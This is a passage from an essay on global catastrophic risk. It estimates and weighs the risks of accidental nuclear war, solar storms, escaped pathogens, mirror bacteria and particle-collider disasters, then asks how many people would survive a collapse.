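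The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because operators would have more time to recognise a false alarm. Taking both countries' missiles off alert half the time would cut the risk by about half.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

If the risk is p every year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a century is

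1 − (1 − p)^100.

| Yearly risk | Chance over a century |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.9% | 60% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 7% | More than 99.9% |

A risk of one in a thousand a year is easy to ignore in any single year, but it adds up to nearly a one in ten chance over a century.

The model's average of 2 percent a year combines very different possible risks, so putting it into this formula does not show that an accidental launch within a century is 87 percent likely. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 4 percent a year, the average is still 2 percent, but the chance of a launch within a century is about 49 percent. The risk also won't stay the same for a hundred years, since governments can change their weapons and procedures.

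### Luck or good safeguards?

Brown thought the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall. He told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously, and that people had been able to overrule the computers. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the Senate investigation to argue that people greatly exaggerate how close these incidents came to war. On this view, a false alarm that officers catch in six minutes is evidence that the checks work.

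The political scientist Scott Sagan is more worried. According to the National Security Archive, he argues that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the two countries. Sagan also thinks that officials who blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoid asking why such a small fault could spread so far through their system.

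Both sides can use the same record because good and mediocre safeguards could both plausibly have produced it. Safeguards that stop 9,999 in every 10,000 serious false alarms would almost certainly have stopped all four of the alarms above, but safeguards that stop only 90 percent would still have had a 66 percent chance of doing so.

More alarms make for a stricter test of the safeguards. If there have been about 63, safeguards that stop 90 percent of them would have had less than a 1 in 700 chance of stopping them all, while safeguards that stop 99 percent would have had a better than even chance. Yet at 1.7 serious alarms a year, a 1 percent failure rate would mean an accidental launch about once every 60 years. So a system that is far too dangerous is still quite likely to go decades without a disaster, as we would expect an excellent one to.

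The risk from future false alarms depends partly on whether the checks that stopped earlier ones would work again. In 1979 and 1980, working sensors contradicted a faulty display at several command posts at once. I therefore agree with Brown about American alarms in calm periods, since they were far from causing a missile launch. The 1983 alarm better supports the other side, because the sensor itself was wrong, tension was high, and the outcome depended more on one officer's judgement.

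### Errors in a crisis

Barrett and colleagues modelled only inadvertent war, where a country mistakenly concludes that it is under attack and believes it is striking back. A leader with accurate information could also start a nuclear war deliberately, for instance to avoid losing a conventional war, and better sensors wouldn't prevent that. President Kennedy's guess about the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis covered war from any cause, so it isn't an estimate of accidental war.

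A crisis makes both kinds of war more likely. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. When tension was high, the intelligence already pointed to an attack, so a false signal from either the satellites or the radars might have been enough. NORAD could even treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it, whereas in a calm period it would have treated the same loss as a fault to repair.

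This is why crises contribute about half of the model's risk even though they are rare. With the average inputs, the two countries would spend about 14 hours a year in crisis, so an hour in a crisis is roughly 600 times as dangerous as an hour in a calm period. The ratio depends heavily on guesses, but it suggests that safeguards tested mostly in calm periods have not been tested under the most dangerous conditions.

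An adversary could deliberately provoke a nuclear war that neither government intended. Barrett and colleagues included the possibility that one country would mistake a nuclear terrorist attack for a strike by the other. This adds little to the risk in their model, but they assume that terrorists wouldn't time an attack to coincide with a crisis. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent adversary might do so, in which case their figure would be too low.

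### Arsenals, treaties and AI in 2026

The world had about 12,200 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and Russia and the United States held nearly 90 percent of them. Missiles on high alert carried about 2,100 of the warheads, almost all American or Russian.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The end of the treaty removes limits on how large a war could be, and the loss of inspections and data exchanges leaves each side knowing less about the other's forces, though it doesn't directly make false alarms more common. The two countries notify each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. That agreement doesn't depend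 on New START, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep observing it.

The United States and Russia can both still launch on warning. Common Dreams (2015) reported that a group of retired American and Russian generals had called for an end to the practice, because enough of each country's forces would survive a first strike to retaliate. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out, nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. Defenders of high alert reply that neither side could reliably check whether the other had stood down, and that a race to put missiles back on alert could make a crisis worse. The generals answered that surviving forces would remove the need for such a race. I find their case persuasive for land-based missiles, provided the submarines are hard enough to find that they would survive a first strike.

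Other nuclear powers could also have an accident. In March 2022, India mistakenly fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and Pakistan didn't retaliate, but because the two countries are neighbours, they would have much less time to assess a warning than the United States or Russia.

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions as militaries adopt AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined either statement. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, which could partly automate retaliation if nuclear explosions had occurred and the leadership had stopped responding. It would still have involved a few officers in a bunker.

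These promises cover the launch decision better than they cover the information behind it. AI could reduce false alarms by comparing more data than an officer can in a few minutes, but it could also leave the officer with one confident assessment and no independent way to check it. In 1979, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers looked at the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites. Keeping a person involved would be much less useful if that person could no longer make those checks.

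### From a launch to extinction

The estimates above are for a launch, which is still several steps from extinction. The other side would have to retaliate on a large scale, the burning cities would have to cause a nuclear winter, and the war and famine together would have to kill everyone, including people in countries that nobody attacked.

Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch this century is 9.5 percent, half of such launches lead to all-out war, and one all-out war in a thousand kills everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is then about 1 in 21,000. The chance that an all-out war kills everyone matters as much to this result as the chance of a mistaken launch, and we can't estimate it from records of false alarms.

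## Which other single points of failure could one accident reach?

Besides sunlight, almost everyone depends on electricity, on the body's defences against germs, and on the Earth staying intact. A single accident could in principle take away any of these, though the evidence is much stronger for some accidents than for others.

| Trigger | What it would disable | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
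| Solar storm | Power grids | Yes, with blackouts lasting hours |
| Escaped pathogen | Health, and the work and trade that depend on people meeting | Yes, and probably worldwide once, in 1977 |
| Escaped mirror bacteria | Immune systems, and the predators that keep bacteria in check | No, because nobody has made them |
| Physics experiment | The Earth itself | No |

### Solar storms and power grids

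On 1 September 1859, the astronomer Richard Carrington saw a solar flare. About 18 hours later, a magnetic storm hit the Earth. Telegraph operators got electric shocks, and some could send messages with their batteries disconnected. In March 1989, a weaker storm shut down Quebec's power grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity for about nine hours.

These storms begin when the Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field creates a voltage along the ground. Where the rock conducts badly, current takes an easier path up through a transformer's earth connection, along a power line and back into the ground at the far end. A grid's own current goes back and forth 50 or 60 times a second, but this extra current is nearly steady. It magnetises the transformer's iron core in one direction, so that for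 part of each cycle the core can't be magnetised any further.

The transformer then draws extra current, which lowers the voltage across the grid and can make protective equipment switch off, as happened in Quebec. It also leaks magnetism into nearby metal parts and heats them, which ruined a transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey during the same storm.

How long a blackout would last depends mostly on whether the transformers are destroyed or the grid's voltage collapses first. A 2008 US National Research Council workshop report included an estimate that a storm like one in 1921 could destroy more than 300 large transformers and cut off power to 130 million Americans, and that full recovery could take 4 to 10 years. In 2012, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, concluded that the most likely worst case was a voltage collapse, after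 which engineers could restart the system in hours or days. A quick collapse might save transformers, because they stop overheating once the grid shuts down.

Experience so far fits the second view better. The 1989 storm destroyed very few transformers, and the storm of May 2024, the strongest in two decades, caused no major blackout. But neither storm was as strong as the one in 1859. Manufacturers can take years to deliver a large transformer, so if a storm destroyed hundreds at once, replacing them would probably take as long as the pessimists expect.

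Statisticians also disagree about how often such storms occur. A 2012 estimate gave a 12 percent chance per decade of a storm like Carrington's, while a 2019 estimate gave less than 2 percent. Telescopes usually show the cloud leaving the Sun a day or so before it reaches Earth, and satellites measure its magnetic field between 15 minutes and an hour before it arrives. Operators can use that time to reduce the load and bring spare generators online. Before a storm, they can also install devices that block the ground current, and keep spare transformers.

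Losing the grids of several rich countries for months would be a global catastrophe, since water pumps, fuel supplies and hospitals need electricity. But it would be unlikely to cause extinction, because more than 600 million people still live without electricity, and everyone did until the nineteenth century.

### Escaped pathogens

Dangerous germs sometimes escape from the laboratories that study them. In 1978, smallpox infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. She was the last person known to have died of the disease. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing after the 2003 epidemic had ended, and in Beijing it spread to other people and killed one of them.

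Only one suspected escape is widely believed to have spread worldwide. An influenza strain that vanished in 1957 reappeared in 1977 almost unchanged, although a virus circulating for those 20 years should have mutated a great deal. Most researchers who have studied it suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The strain mainly infected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to it before.

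The origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled. Advisers to the World Health Organization said in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural jump from animals, but that they couldn't rule out a laboratory accident without data that China hadn't shared.

A 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe* found reports of 309 laboratory infections and 16 escapes between 2000 and 2021. The true numbers are surely higher, because no worldwide system requires laboratories to report accidents and many have reasons not to. But these numbers don't measure the chance of a pandemic, because most of the germs in such records spread poorly between people or are treatable.

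For a germ that does spread well, the yearly risk from one laboratory is

chance of a pandemic = chance of an infected worker × chance that the infection spreads out of control.

In 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that research on highly transmissible influenza would start a pandemic. From American records, they estimated about 2 infections for every 1,000 years of work in a high-security laboratory, and they put the chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic at 5 to 60 percent. Each laboratory would therefore have a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 11 percent chance.

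Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did this kind of research, estimated that with the extra precautions in his own laboratory, such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that this was more than twice the age of the universe. A figure that low requires every precaution to work as planned, and past laboratory accidents have largely involved precautions that failed.

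Even a pandemic that began with a laboratory accident would be unlikely to kill everyone. Most stored pathogens came from nature, and humanity has already survived them. An accidental escape would also start with a few people in a known place, whereas a deliberate release could start in many places at once. After an escape, the disease would have to spread from person to person as a natural one does, with nobody deliberately infecting those it missed. A pathogen that researchers had altered would be more worrying, because our ancestors' survival is no evidence that we would survive it. To reduce the risk of accidents, governments could require laboratories to report them, limit the most dangerous work to a few sites away from cities, and refuse to fund experiments whose benefits don't justify the risk.

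### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and the biologists who first warned about the danger thought it would take at least ten years.

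The danger is that immune systems would struggle to recognise and destroy mirror bacteria. Immune cells detect bacteria partly by molecules that fit their receptors. They then cut up the bacterium's proteins with enzymes and display the pieces, which prompts the body to make antibodies. Mirror molecules would fit many of the receptors badly, and the enzymes could hardly cut mirror proteins. When researchers injected animals with mirror-image proteins, the animals made few or no antibodies.

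The viruses that kill bacteria couldn't reproduce inside a mirror cell either, and the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest one. People, farm animals, crops and soil could therefore all lose their protection at once, which makes a mirror cell a very different threat from an ordinary escaped germ.

Adamala and 37 other scientists, writing in *Science* in 2024, couldn't rule out that mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not support the work. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell. The group didn't object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

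Sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium would find enough to eat, since most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a photosynthetic microbe could live on light, carbon dioxide and minerals. Parts of the immune system might also work better against mirror cells than the group fears. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image proteins in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that complete mirror organisms are so far off that fear of them shouldn't halt research on mirror molecules.

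Settling how well mirror bacteria would grow in the wild would require making some, so this evidence will stay indirect. That seems a good reason for caution, especially as the known benefits come from mirror molecules, which can be made without a living mirror cell. In February 2025, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California, where a 1975 meeting had set safety rules for genetic engineering, urged that nobody create mirror life. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium the same year. Neither group can enforce its advice, but prevention should be easier here than with most risks, because building a mirror bacterium would take years of deliberate and expensive work.

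### Strangelets, vacuum decay and the Moon

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York, smashed atomic nuclei together from the summer of 2000 until 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). Before it started, some people feared it might destroy the Earth, so the laboratory asked a group of physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues quickly dismissed black holes, because gravity in these collisions would be far too weak to form one, and gave more space to two other possibilities.

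One possibility is vacuum decay. Physicists think that empty space can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. If ours isn't the most stable state, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The other was a strangelet. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down, and a strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contains many "strange" quarks. For one to be dangerous, four things would have to be true:

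- strange matter is stable in bulk without outside pressure;
- very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm;
- a collision between nuclei can make one;
- the lump has a negative electric charge.

The charge matters because a positive strangelet would collect electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever it landed in (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*). A negative one would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until the whole planet was a ball with a radius of about 100 metres. Jaffe and colleagues considered all four conditions unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect either of the last two.

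They also had evidence that didn't depend on theories about strange matter. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly collide with other matter. Iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon about 10^28 times, with as much energy as in earlier Brookhaven experiments, and the Moon is still there. For vacuum decay, physicists had counted about 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. The review expected RHIC to produce 2 × 10^11, so the chance that it would be the first to cause a disaster was at most

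2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36.

The cosmic-ray argument has a gap for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any strangelet it makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and probably breaks up in its next collision. RHIC's beams met head-on, so a strangelet made there could have been almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore considered rarer head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into gas clouds, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen.

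But this argument also has a gap, as Jaffe and colleagues noted. A strangelet that decayed after a fraction of a second would never reach a star, but it might last long enough to start absorbing matter in the laboratory. Kent (2000) examined such flaws in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* and pointed out that they don't weaken the theoretical case against negative strangelets.

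Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the observation selection effect also makes the Earth's survival biased evidence here. They avoided this bias by reasoning from the Earth's rather late formation. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed earlier, before a disaster could strike. From this they calculated that such natural disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. Natural collisions should be at least 1,000 times as likely as a collider to cause one, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the collider risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

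| Danger and evidence | Upper limit for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|
| Vacuum decay, from past cosmic-ray collisions (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 in 10^36 |
| Strangelets, from the Moon's survival (Jaffe and colleagues) | 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions |
| Strangelets, from supernovae (Dar and colleagues) | 1 in 50 million, or 1 in 500,000 for a slow destruction |
| Any of these disasters, from the Earth's age (Tegmark and Bostrom) | 1 in 100 billion |

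These are upper limits, not estimates, so the true risk could be zero. But some of them are less reassuring when multiplied by the world's population, as Kent (2003) did in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion people allows an average of 120 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance allows 60,000. Kent argued that to be consistent with ordinary radiation rules, the limit would have to be nearer to 1 in 10^15 a year, even without counting future generations.

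Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their upper limit on the risk was 2 in a billion per year, which over that time would allow more than a 50% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed such remarks and relied on their theoretical arguments instead. Kent thought that position might be defensible, but it wasn't the one the public had heard when the collider got permission to start.

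The collider's clean record adds only a little evidence of safety. It made more than 300 trillion collisions, according to WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory's collider goes out with a bang* (2026), about 1,500 times the number of gold collisions in the review's calculations. But the total includes collisions between protons, which are much less likely to make strangelets. The limits grow with the number of collisions, so a longer or busier run needs a new calculation.

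### When a mistake is likelier than the disaster

A calculated risk of one in a billion is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed).

When the first term is tiny, the second can be much larger. The first row below is Ord and colleagues' example, and the others change one number at a time.

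| Report's figure | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller, as in the second row, barely reduces the overall risk. Adding a second, independent argument reduces it far more. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million, as in the third row.

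A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The supernova argument for RHIC takes about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would mean a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction for selection effects.

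Even that correction may be wrong. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* argues that the calculation works only if a disaster can stop a habitable planet from forming as easily as it can destroy one afterwards. Vacuum decay would presumably do both, but a strangelet can destroy a planet only after it has formed.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the larger collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15 percent, and they thought it overconfident to assume this without a good argument.

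There is such an argument for strangelets. If the reasoning about the Moon and supernovae failed, negative strangelets would be no more likely to exist, and all four conditions would still have to hold. Most flawed arguments for safety are about things that are safe anyway, so the last row of the table seems a better guide to RHIC than the first, though nobody can reliably measure the difference.

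Ord and colleagues argue that the same reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it is safe, but without any plausible mechanism for catastrophe, *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if it had a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in 10 million.

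Ord and colleagues praise the safety study of black holes at CERN for using several arguments. The study gave reasons to expect such black holes to evaporate, and reasons to think that harmless cosmic-ray collisions would still be good evidence of safety if they didn't. And if a black hole could quickly consume the Earth, others like it should already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" that tries to prove the experiment dangerous, while Kent wants society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes the experiment. These remedies are all meant to prevent a disaster, because nobody would be left afterward to respond or recover.

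### Do large disasters really have one cause?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful people are. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, water pumps stopped, a valve stuck open, and a control room light made the valve appear closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling. None of these faults alone would have melted the reactor's core.

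Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, also think that research on extinction pays too much attention to spectacular events. They calculate risk by multiplying the hazard, people's vulnerability to it, and their exposure, meaning the ways the hazard can reach that vulnerability. A small shock to a badly weakened society could then do as much harm as a large shock to a healthy one. The "boring" apocalypses are slow collapses in which no single event looks important enough to worry about.

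Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, shows how this could get worse as technology advances. If a system needs all of its N parts, and they fail independently with chances F1, F2 and so on, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F1) × (1 − F2) × … × (1 − FN).

An old family farm needed people to run it, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the farm had a 3 percent chance of failing. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips, remote servers and much else, and with 100 such parts the chance would be 63 percent. In a mild example from May 2024, a solar storm caused errors in satellite navigation that stopped some American farmers from planting.

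If each of the 100 parts had an independent backup that was just as reliable, the farm's chance of failure would fall to about 1 percent. Manheim accepts that designers can make systems robust, as they have with computer networks, but thinks they usually prepare only for the faults they expect. He suggests that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the chance of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will approach certainty. This assumes that at least one vital system keeps trading resilience for efficiency, that society never becomes rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, and that some weaknesses stay hard to find. Manheim says the hypothesis would fail if any of these assumptions were false.

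Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe arises within the global system itself. On that view, it is misleading to blame the Sun for a long blackout after a solar storm. A storm of the same strength did little harm in 1859 because people had little electrical equipment for it to damage. The paper's distinction between hazard, vulnerability and amplification also fits the nuclear false alarm.

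That criticism is right about power grids and, to a large extent, about pandemics, where travel, crowding and weak health systems affect how far a disease spreads. It is much weaker for the physics disasters, because no institution could be resilient enough to survive the conversion of the Earth into strange matter. Liu and colleagues accept that a few hazards are so extreme that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, and they give a high-energy physics experiment as an example.

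Cases between these extremes differ in who shares the weakness. Liu and colleagues separate vulnerabilities that people have built, such as a centralised power grid, from those that come with being human, such as the need for food, air and light. A trigger that exploits the first kind could wreck the modern economy but would do much less harm to people who live outside it. Mirror bacteria or a loss of sunlight would exploit the second kind, so even a subsistence farmer who had never used electricity would be in danger.

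## Would anyone survive a catastrophe that nobody is directing?

Some people would probably survive most disasters that nobody is directing. About 8.3 billion people live across six continents and thousands of islands, and nobody would be hunting down those the disaster missed. Submarine crews spend months away from everyone else, a few peoples have almost no contact with the outside world, and some households store years of food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that an undirected disaster would have to be present everywhere, travel wherever people go, or ruin the environment or society people depend on to reach everyone.

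The forum post *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low* puts the chance of extinction from all known threats except AI below 0.01 percent over the next hundred years. It argues that people in bunkers could survive anything except an agent hunting them down or an Earth that stayed uninhabitable for thousands of years. One reader replied that being unable to think of how something could kill everyone is poor evidence that it couldn't, and gave mirror bacteria as an example. The post's author agreed that mirror bacteria were the most serious biological threat they knew of, but still thought the risk was low.

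### Three catastrophes, from bad to nearly total

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez tried to answer the question more carefully in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). She supposed that almost all of the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government had failed for more than six months, and asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

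| Killed | Left alive | Other damage assumed | Example | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | A pandemic | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | 1 to 10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | War with nuclear and biological weapons | 10 to 30% |

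Rodriguez described these chances in words such as "very unlikely" and gave a scale for them. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) quotes that scale. The last two cases involve wars, but nobody in them is trying to kill everyone.

In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she thinks hunger and fighting over supplies could reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million, which would make the aftermath deadlier than the pandemic. One commenter found this far too pessimistic, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could farm the best half of the land, and that the Black Death didn't reduce the amount of food per survivor. Another feared that industry would collapse because workers would stay at home to avoid infection.

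The second case also includes up to ten years of cold. In the climate models Rodriguez used, temperatures fall by 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5 to 10 °C in the Southern. She expects farming to continue in New Zealand and Australia, and possibly in parts of South America and central Africa. Fallout would also be uneven. She scaled down a Cold War estimate to fit today's smaller arsenals and calculated that fallout could be lethal across up to 7.5 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. She guesses that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive.

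In the third case, only 0.01 percent of humanity is left, and stored food is no longer scarce. The 800,000 survivors would eat 160,000 tonnes of grain a year at 200 kg each, and the world normally stores thousands of times that much, most of which would rot before anyone could eat it. Rodriguez worries more about droughts, storms and disease, which she thinks would probably reduce the survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors, even if infrastructure and climate are undamaged.

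These are one person's judgements, and she spent only about an hour on some of the questions in the third case. She calls the work a first step.

### How many groups would have to fail?

Much of Rodriguez's optimism comes from a short calculation. If the survivors live in n separate groups, and each has the same independent chance q of dying out, then

P(extinction) = q^n.

| 800,000 survivors living in | Chance that each group dies out | Chance of extinction |
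|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Humanity can survive even if nearly every group dies out. But the formula makes scattering look safer than it is, because small groups are more fragile. If the survivors live in 8,000 groups of 100 and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, extinction is practically impossible. If each group's chance is 99.99 percent, extinction is 45 percent likely. Nobody knows enough about such groups to tell 99 percent from 99.99 percent.

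The groups' fates wouldn't be fully independent either. A nuclear winter would chill all of them at once, and Rodriguez suggests that shock and distrust might make cooperation harder everywhere. If s is the chance of something that kills every group together, the formula becomes

P(extinction) = s + (1 − s) × q^n.

With s at 1 percent, the probability in the first row of the table rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 100, and adding more groups barely lowers it. Rodriguez's estimate of 1 to 10 percent for the second case is far higher than the simple formula gives for any q she considers plausible. Most of her estimate presumably reflects shared causes and her doubts about the method.

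### How few people could start again?

A minimum viable population is the smallest one that is likely to last. Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of each sex and enough genetic variety to avoid serious inbreeding. The lower figure comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who noted that groups of about 70 people seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. He assumed that 100 would be enough if they lived close together in a healthy environment.

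Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, gives a slightly higher figure. In a passage quoted in the replies to *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low*, he cites DNA evidence that the Maori of New Zealand descend from about 70 women and a similar number of men. He concludes that a few hundred people in one place should have enough genetic variety to repopulate the world.

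Rodriguez adds that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The population has higher rates of several inherited diseases but still grew quickly. This is good evidence that a small group can grow despite inbreeding, but weak evidence that one could survive alone after a catastrophe, since those 350 people lived among much larger populations that they could trade with.

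Ecologists normally also require a minimum viable population to withstand bad harvests, epidemics and bad luck, such as a generation with very few girls. In 2007, Traill and colleagues reviewed estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. People can store food and plan ahead, so they might need fewer. The plausible range is therefore about a hundred to several thousand people. Even 4,200 would be only one in 2 million of those alive today. But they would have to be in contact with each other, which is harder to achieve than having that many survivors scattered around the world.

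### Islands that could feed themselves

The best places to look for such a group are remote islands that grow more food than their people eat. In 2022, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared how well 38 island countries could cope with a sudden loss of sunlight. They rated Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu highest, and expected all five to be able to feed their people even after a severe nuclear winter. Wilson and other colleagues then found that the food New Zealand normally exports could feed its own people almost four times over. If a nuclear winter cut production by 61 percent, what remained of that food could still feed them about one and a half times over.

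These results agree with the global famine study described earlier. But New Zealand imports all of its refined fuel, and its farms need diesel, fertiliser and spare parts. Without them, it might not be able to feed 5 million people. That would be a disaster for the country, but a few thousand survivors would be enough to prevent extinction.

People could also build refuges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Karim Jebari's proposal for self-sufficient, continuously occupied underground shelters. Nick Beckstead argued that such shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection. His argument is stronger for a fast epidemic than for a long period of darkness, since a submarine crew eventually runs out of food.

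### Scattered and unskilled

Suppose the 800,000 survivors were scattered in bands of ten, too small to last on their own. A rough distance between neighbouring bands is

distance = √(land area ÷ number of bands).

The world has about 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, so 80,000 bands would be about 40 km apart, and groups of 100 about 130 km apart. People can walk that far, although the calculation spreads them evenly and ignores seas and mountains. Rodriguez expects survivors to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and to signal with fires or salvaged radios. They might avoid each other for fear of disease or attack, but she thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all do so for a whole generation.

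Lack of skill is a more serious objection. Rodriguez describes European expeditions whose members starved in places where local people lived well. The men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. She replies that survivors would have books, tools and a "grace period" when they could live on leftover supplies while they learned. She checked a popular survival handbook and found almost everything those explorers had needed to know. But survivors would still need a lot of practice to do what the handbook describes, such as hunting seals.

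Her better reply is that many people already have the skills. Between 1 and 2 billion people live by subsistence farming, and if only a tenth of them had the land, seeds and tools to continue, at least 100 million people could keep farming. This argument is strongest for disasters that don't change the climate. In a nuclear winter, farmers' knowledge of local crops might be useless even on their own land.

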